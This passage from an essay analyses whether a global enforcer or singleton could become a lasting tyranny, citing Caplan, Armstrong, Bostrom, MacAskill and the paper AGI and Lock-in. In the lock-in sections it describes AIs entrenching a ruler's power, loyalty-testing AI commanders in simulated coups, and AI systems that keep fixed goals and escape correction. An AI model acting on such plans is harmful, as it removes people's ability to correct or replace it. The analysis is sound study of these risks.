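A power to suspend one ban or close one programme is useful only while the enforcer obeys it. If the system stopped obeying, people would need another way to correct it, and Bostrom argues that a singleton would lack most of the pressures that correct states. When a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, inventions from abroad may eventually reach it, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. People under a bad singleton would have none of this help, because no country would be outside its control.

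Several of these pressures combined in East Germany. Most of its citizens could watch West German television, and in 1989 tens of thousands of them left through neighbouring countries. The government opened the Berlin Wall that November, and the state disappeared within a year. Citizens of a world government that used the same methods would have no foreign broadcasts to watch and no other country to escape to.

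The loss is smaller if the enforcer has narrow powers. If it only banned a few weapons, states would still compete over everything else, and a country with a disastrous farm policy could still lose people to its neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies for this reason. But other states could not correct the enforcer itself. The variety would also last only as long as the singleton allowed it, so it protects better against honest mistakes than against a takeover by people who want to end that variety.

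Somin (2017) adds in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that a world government would make the problem of ignorant voters worse. This is probably partly because voters would have no other government to compare it with. Today, a voter who wonders whether home inspections are necessary can learn a lot from a country that manages without them.

### Caplan's estimate of lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst version of this danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. Totalitarian regimes demand complete submission from their people, and those of the twentieth century killed tens of millions. In extracts from a draft on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years, when it lost the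 Second World War. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

Caplan's answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian regime can last only if each new leader is as committed as the one before. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously far behind, but they may lose faith in the system as a result. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, and the main technological danger as anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

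He gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and admitted that this involved guesswork. The figure averages over futures with and without a world government. If a world government had a 20% chance of emerging in that period, and all the danger came from those futures, the risk once one existed would be 25%.

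*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk below 1% over roughly the next century. That is consistent with Caplan's 5%, which would be about 0.5% per century if the risk were spread evenly over the thousand years. But the two estimates measure somewhat different things, as 80,000 Hours is considering regimes that last for many millennia or forever, and includes those that dominate only a large part of the world.

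The lower estimate assumes that a dictator who had the technology to entrench a regime permanently, and tried to, would have about a 5% chance of success. 80,000 Hours puts the chance this low partly because it expects other people to resist. That expectation is reasonable for a dictator who still has to conquer the world, but less so for one who takes over an enforcer that has already disarmed everybody else.

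Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government, which might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In a post on Econlib (2008), he said that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. His warning relies heavily on that judgement, because someone who expects an easily made weapon could share all his fears about succession and still want an enforcer.

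### Armstrong's reading of history

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew a more hopeful lesson from much of the same history in his essay *Singleton*. He looked for governments that had changed without a popular revolution, since a world tyranny with mass surveillance could presumably prevent one. The Soviet Union and China improved from within after Stalin and Mao died. Britain became more democratic during the nineteenth century. Other countries, including Germany and Italy between the wars, went from democracy to tyranny.

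Armstrong tentatively concluded that dictatorships are not very stable and that people should not think of them as "attractors", the states towards which governments naturally move. He thought regimes were most likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent change, and unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. If he is right, an enforcer that begins with a war is more dangerous than one that begins with a treaty, and the early decades are the time to watch it most closely. He called this picture very informal and said the evidence needed systematic study.

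The regimes in his examples had neighbours, and Armstrong recognized that this might matter a lot. He wondered whether Britain would have democratized in the same way without revolutionary France, and whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have collapsed if so many people had not been able to leave. He suggested studying isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but admitted there are no good examples of large, isolated and recent democracies.

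The shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 and tightly restricted foreign contact for most of that time. Their government fell 15 years after American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. This history fits Bostrom's argument about outside pressure better than it fits the hope that tyrannies reform themselves, though one case is weak evidence and the shogunate was far from totalitarian.

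Whether a singleton tends toward tyranny depends on how its chance of turning bad compares with its chance of reforming. If a good singleton has a chance *g* of turning bad each year, and a bad one has a chance *r* of reforming, then over a long enough period the singleton will be bad for a share *g*/(*g* + *r*) of the time. If *g* is 0.1% and *r* is 1%, that share is 9%. If better surveillance cut *r* to 0.01% and left *g* unchanged, the share would be 91%.

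Armstrong's evidence for these rates comes from a world where rulers die and have rivals. Future technology might lower both rates. If each fell a hundredfold, the share would still be 9%, but a good singleton would last 100,000 years on average before turning bad, and a bad one would last 10,000 years before reforming. Whether people lived under a good or a bad singleton would then depend almost entirely on how the system began.

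### The arithmetic of lasting

If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapse or reform every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Cutting the yearly risk tenfold makes the regime last about ten times as long on average.

| Yearly chance of collapse or reform | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
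| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically none |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A regime would have to keep its yearly risk of ending to about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting Caplan's thousand years. A regime that lasts 50 years on average has a yearly risk of about 2%, so it would have to cut that risk by a factor of roughly 30.

Assuming a constant risk of collapse is a simplification, because regimes are weaker at some times than others. Suppose a ruler dies every 25 years, each succession brings a 20% chance of collapse, and nothing else threatens the regime. The regime would have a 41% chance of surviving the four successions in a century, but only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of surviving the 40 in a thousand years. If the ruler never needed a successor, this risk would disappear.

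### How AI could remove the usual causes of change

The physicist Jess Riedel defined lock-in using Bostrom's concept of a singleton. According to *What is lock-in?*, he said that if an advanced AI forms a singleton and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later explained in *AGI and Lock-in* how this could happen. Their argument applies to any stable set of values, good or bad, but it shows how a tyrant could deal with the things that have ended past tyrannies.

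One of these is death. A ruler could put the army, the police and the surveillance systems under an AI that kept pursuing the same goals after the ruler died. Caplan's dilemma would not arise, because the AI would not need to send a successor abroad to study.

Disloyal officials are another danger to dictators, who can't be certain what a general will do in a coup. But a dictator could test an AI commander in thousands of simulated coups, keep a version that stayed loyal in all of them, and copy it into every post. This would work only if the simulations resembled a real coup closely enough and the AI could not tell a simulation from the real thing.

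Values can also drift as each generation reinterprets what it inherited. People who want to preserve an AI's goals could store many copies of the data and regularly restore any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose the data fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. If five copies were compared once a year, a majority would have the same wrong bit about once in 12,500 years. With seven copies, this would happen about once in 3.6 billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a faulty update sent to all seven would corrupt every copy within a day, leaving no correct majority to restore from.

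Exact copying preserves the system's instructions but doesn't settle what they require in a new situation. An instruction to protect the nation might mean very little after a thousand years of migration and merged minds. The builders could keep an unchanged copy of the original AI and ask it about each new case, but it would have to understand a world very different from the one they tested it in.

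The argument also assumes that the builders can make an AI pursue the goal they intend. If they fail, the system might be just as durable but pursue something that nobody wanted, not even the tyrant. If they design the AI to accept correction, somebody must have the authority to correct it, and the problem of succession returns. A tyrant who wanted permanent rule would have to either give up the ability to fix mistakes or trust an heir with it.

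*AGI and Lock-in* gives its longest estimates for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and equip to defend itself. A dictator who controlled one country would be much weaker. A protective singleton might already have the power the argument requires, since its builders would have given it the means to defeat every rival.

Some people who take lock-in seriously consider it a weak point in their own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Cold Takes called its earlier discussion of societies that last for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much fuller argument, but nobody has been able to test the kind of institution it describes for even one human lifetime.

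A regime might not need such advanced technology at the start. A group that holds power for a few decades could use the time to develop better ways of holding it, which would then gain it more time. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity" in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought. If a regime's yearly risk of falling began at 1% and halved every 50 years, its chance of never falling would be about 49%. With a constant risk of 1%, it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years.

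MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. If power can build on itself, an expiry date must come while people can still enforce it. A 20-year term would therefore be much safer than a 200-year term, even if the enforcer sincerely promised to step down in both cases.

### Comparing tyranny with catastrophe

Armstrong regarded a stable world tyranny as an existential risk, because it would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve even if it killed nobody. His standard for an acceptable singleton was modest: it must be at least as good as any developed democracy today. He chose this standard because people with very different ideas of a perfect society could agree on it.

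Suppose an enforcer would reduce the chance of human extinction this century from 10% to 2%, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The enforcer would then be worth building if it brought less than an 8% chance of permanent tyranny.

People who discuss world government often argue about particular safeguards, such as complete transparency, but Armstrong thought most of these arguments were beside the point. Showing that an open singleton is safer than a secretive one doesn't show whether either is safe enough. A safeguard changes the decision to build a singleton only if the risk the singleton would remove is greater than the risk of tyranny with the safeguard but smaller than the risk of tyranny without it.

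| Chance of tyranny if the enforcer is open | Chance of tyranny if it is secretive | What follows when it removes an 8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Both versions are worth building |
| 5% | 12% | Only the open version is worth building |
| 15% | 30% | Neither version is worth building |

Armstrong's test concerns whether to create a singleton, but safeguards can still matter after people have decided to create one. In the first row, openness would remove two-thirds of the risk of tyranny. Designers would have good reason to include it unless openness helped attackers so much that the enforcer stopped fewer of them.

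The comparison also depends on how bad tyranny is. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, could rebuild, but people living under a permanent tyranny could not. If the tyranny were four times as bad as the catastrophe, an enforcer that removed an 8% risk of catastrophe would be worth building only if the chance of tyranny were under 2%. A tyranny that lasted a century on average would be much less bad than extinction, so the enforcer could be worth building at a higher risk of tyranny. Armstrong and those who fear lock-in disagree about how likely a tyranny is to last, and the answer also affects how much weight tyranny deserves.

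An enforcer could also do great harm without becoming a tyranny. MacAskill measures the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if people survived. In an illustration close to his own views, the chance of survival this century is 80%, and a future in which people survive is 10% as good as the best feasible one. An enforcer that raised the chance of survival to 88% would do no good overall if it also reduced the quality of that future to about 9.1%. A cautious system that discouraged new ways of living might do that without imprisoning anybody. But an enforcer that prevented wars and arms races might also raise the quality of the future, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate either effect.

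### Doing without a single enforcer

If the danger comes from concentrating power, people could try to protect themselves without concentrating it. Peterson and colleagues distinguish three ways of monitoring dangerous technology. In traditional surveillance, a central authority watches everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. In a fully transparent society, citizens also watch the authorities, which restrains abuse but destroys privacy. The third way, which Peterson and colleagues prefer, is their decentralized network of automatic monitors with agreed tripwires. It is meant to avoid both abuse and the loss of privacy.

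William Binney, then a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, began an early experiment called ThinThread, which filtered data and automatically encrypted information about individuals. Officials could read that information only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. The experiment suggests that monitoring with privacy protections is technically possible, but also that an agency may drop the protections and keep the monitoring.

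A decentralized network would make this harder because no single agency could change the rules, but every part of it would need secure software. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, yet the world has built a multi-trillion-dollar computer industry on insecure foundations. They doubt that even a major attack would change this, because panicked organizations would spend more on familiar methods that don't work. They hope that secure systems can grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, much as personal computers displaced mainframes.

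They also think defending against an attack with advanced nanotechnology is much more achievable than preventing one. If everyone had good defences, nobody would need to find every attacker beforehand. This approach is safer than a singleton wherever defence takes fewer resources than attack, but that may not be true for some weapons. Their network would also hold a monopoly of force, so if an attacker or a dishonest developer corrupted the software in every part of it, people would have no separate power to turn to.

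Others would have many AIs police each other, one of the global solutions that Turchin and colleagues describe. If one AI turned bad, the rest could stop it. This works if the AIs have different weaknesses and none can gain a decisive lead. But AIs with different goals might fight or compete to build better weapons unless they had an agreed way to settle disputes, and such an agreement could make them a singleton.

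How the number of independent powers affects the risk depends on what each can destroy. A discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias compares a civilization to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, this person must get through a thousand months without a suicidal mood. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mood each month, the person would have a 37% chance of living that long. A singleton that controlled everything would face the same problem, because one disastrous decision could be final.

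Ten separate societies would be safer than one if each could destroy only itself, since all ten would have to fail. But if each had weapons that could kill everyone, and the risks were independent, the chance of surviving a thousand months would fall to about one in 22,000. A participant in the discussion made this point about the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and suggested that it might be better to minimize the number of actors with such power. The case against a single enforcer is therefore stronger the better societies can protect themselves from each other, so it is weakest in the world of easily made weapons that people want an enforcer to deal with.

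### Whether a singleton could hold together

An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could stay coherent, so neither permanent protection nor permanent tyranny is possible. On this view, any system of values contains assumptions about the world that its own success will overturn. The essay's example is American liberty, which was a fairly clear idea in the eighteenth century but has become ambiguous in the society it helped create. A powerful AI would change the world much faster, so its values would become outdated sooner.

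The essay also predicts divisions inside any large system. A singleton would need separate parts for different jobs, and each would develop its own interests, as armies, intelligence agencies and industries do within a state. People usually set such conflicting interests aside when they face a common enemy, but a singleton would have no outside enemy. Its parts would therefore compete for control until their rivalry destroyed its original purpose.

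An AI that could prove it would keep its values and cooperate with its own copies might avoid this problem. Palladium notes that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on such designs for about twenty years without success, and links this failure to theorems in mathematical logic. Under Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, for example, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

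These theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, which is different from what it can reliably do. Engineers can't prove that an aircraft will never crash, but they can make crashes very rare. A regime that can't prove its own stability, but has a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year, has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. So the theorems count against guaranteed or perpetual stability, but a tyranny could still last long enough to be a disaster.

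The argument about values is also strongest against an AI that tries to direct the whole future. An enforcer with a narrow task relies on fewer assumptions that could become outdated. The instruction "Prevent anyone from releasing a germ that could kill a billion people" may stay clear for a long time, even if biology changes a lot. Internal rivalry would still be a problem for a system with many human officials, but less so for a simple machine that applies a list of banned activities and has no interests of its own.

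A reader of Armstrong's essay similarly objected that unification would only turn wars between states into conflicts between groups within one state. Another reader, in the comments on *Singleton*, answered that warring political parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations. This is usually true of parties that compete in elections and have no armies. But if the enforcer's departments fought over its weapons, the conflict could be worse than an ordinary war, because no outside power would be strong enough to stop it.

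If Palladium is right that every singleton must eventually break apart, a tyranny would end, but its subjects might have to survive a war between its parts. A good enforcer would break apart too, and the easily made weapons it had kept under control would still exist.
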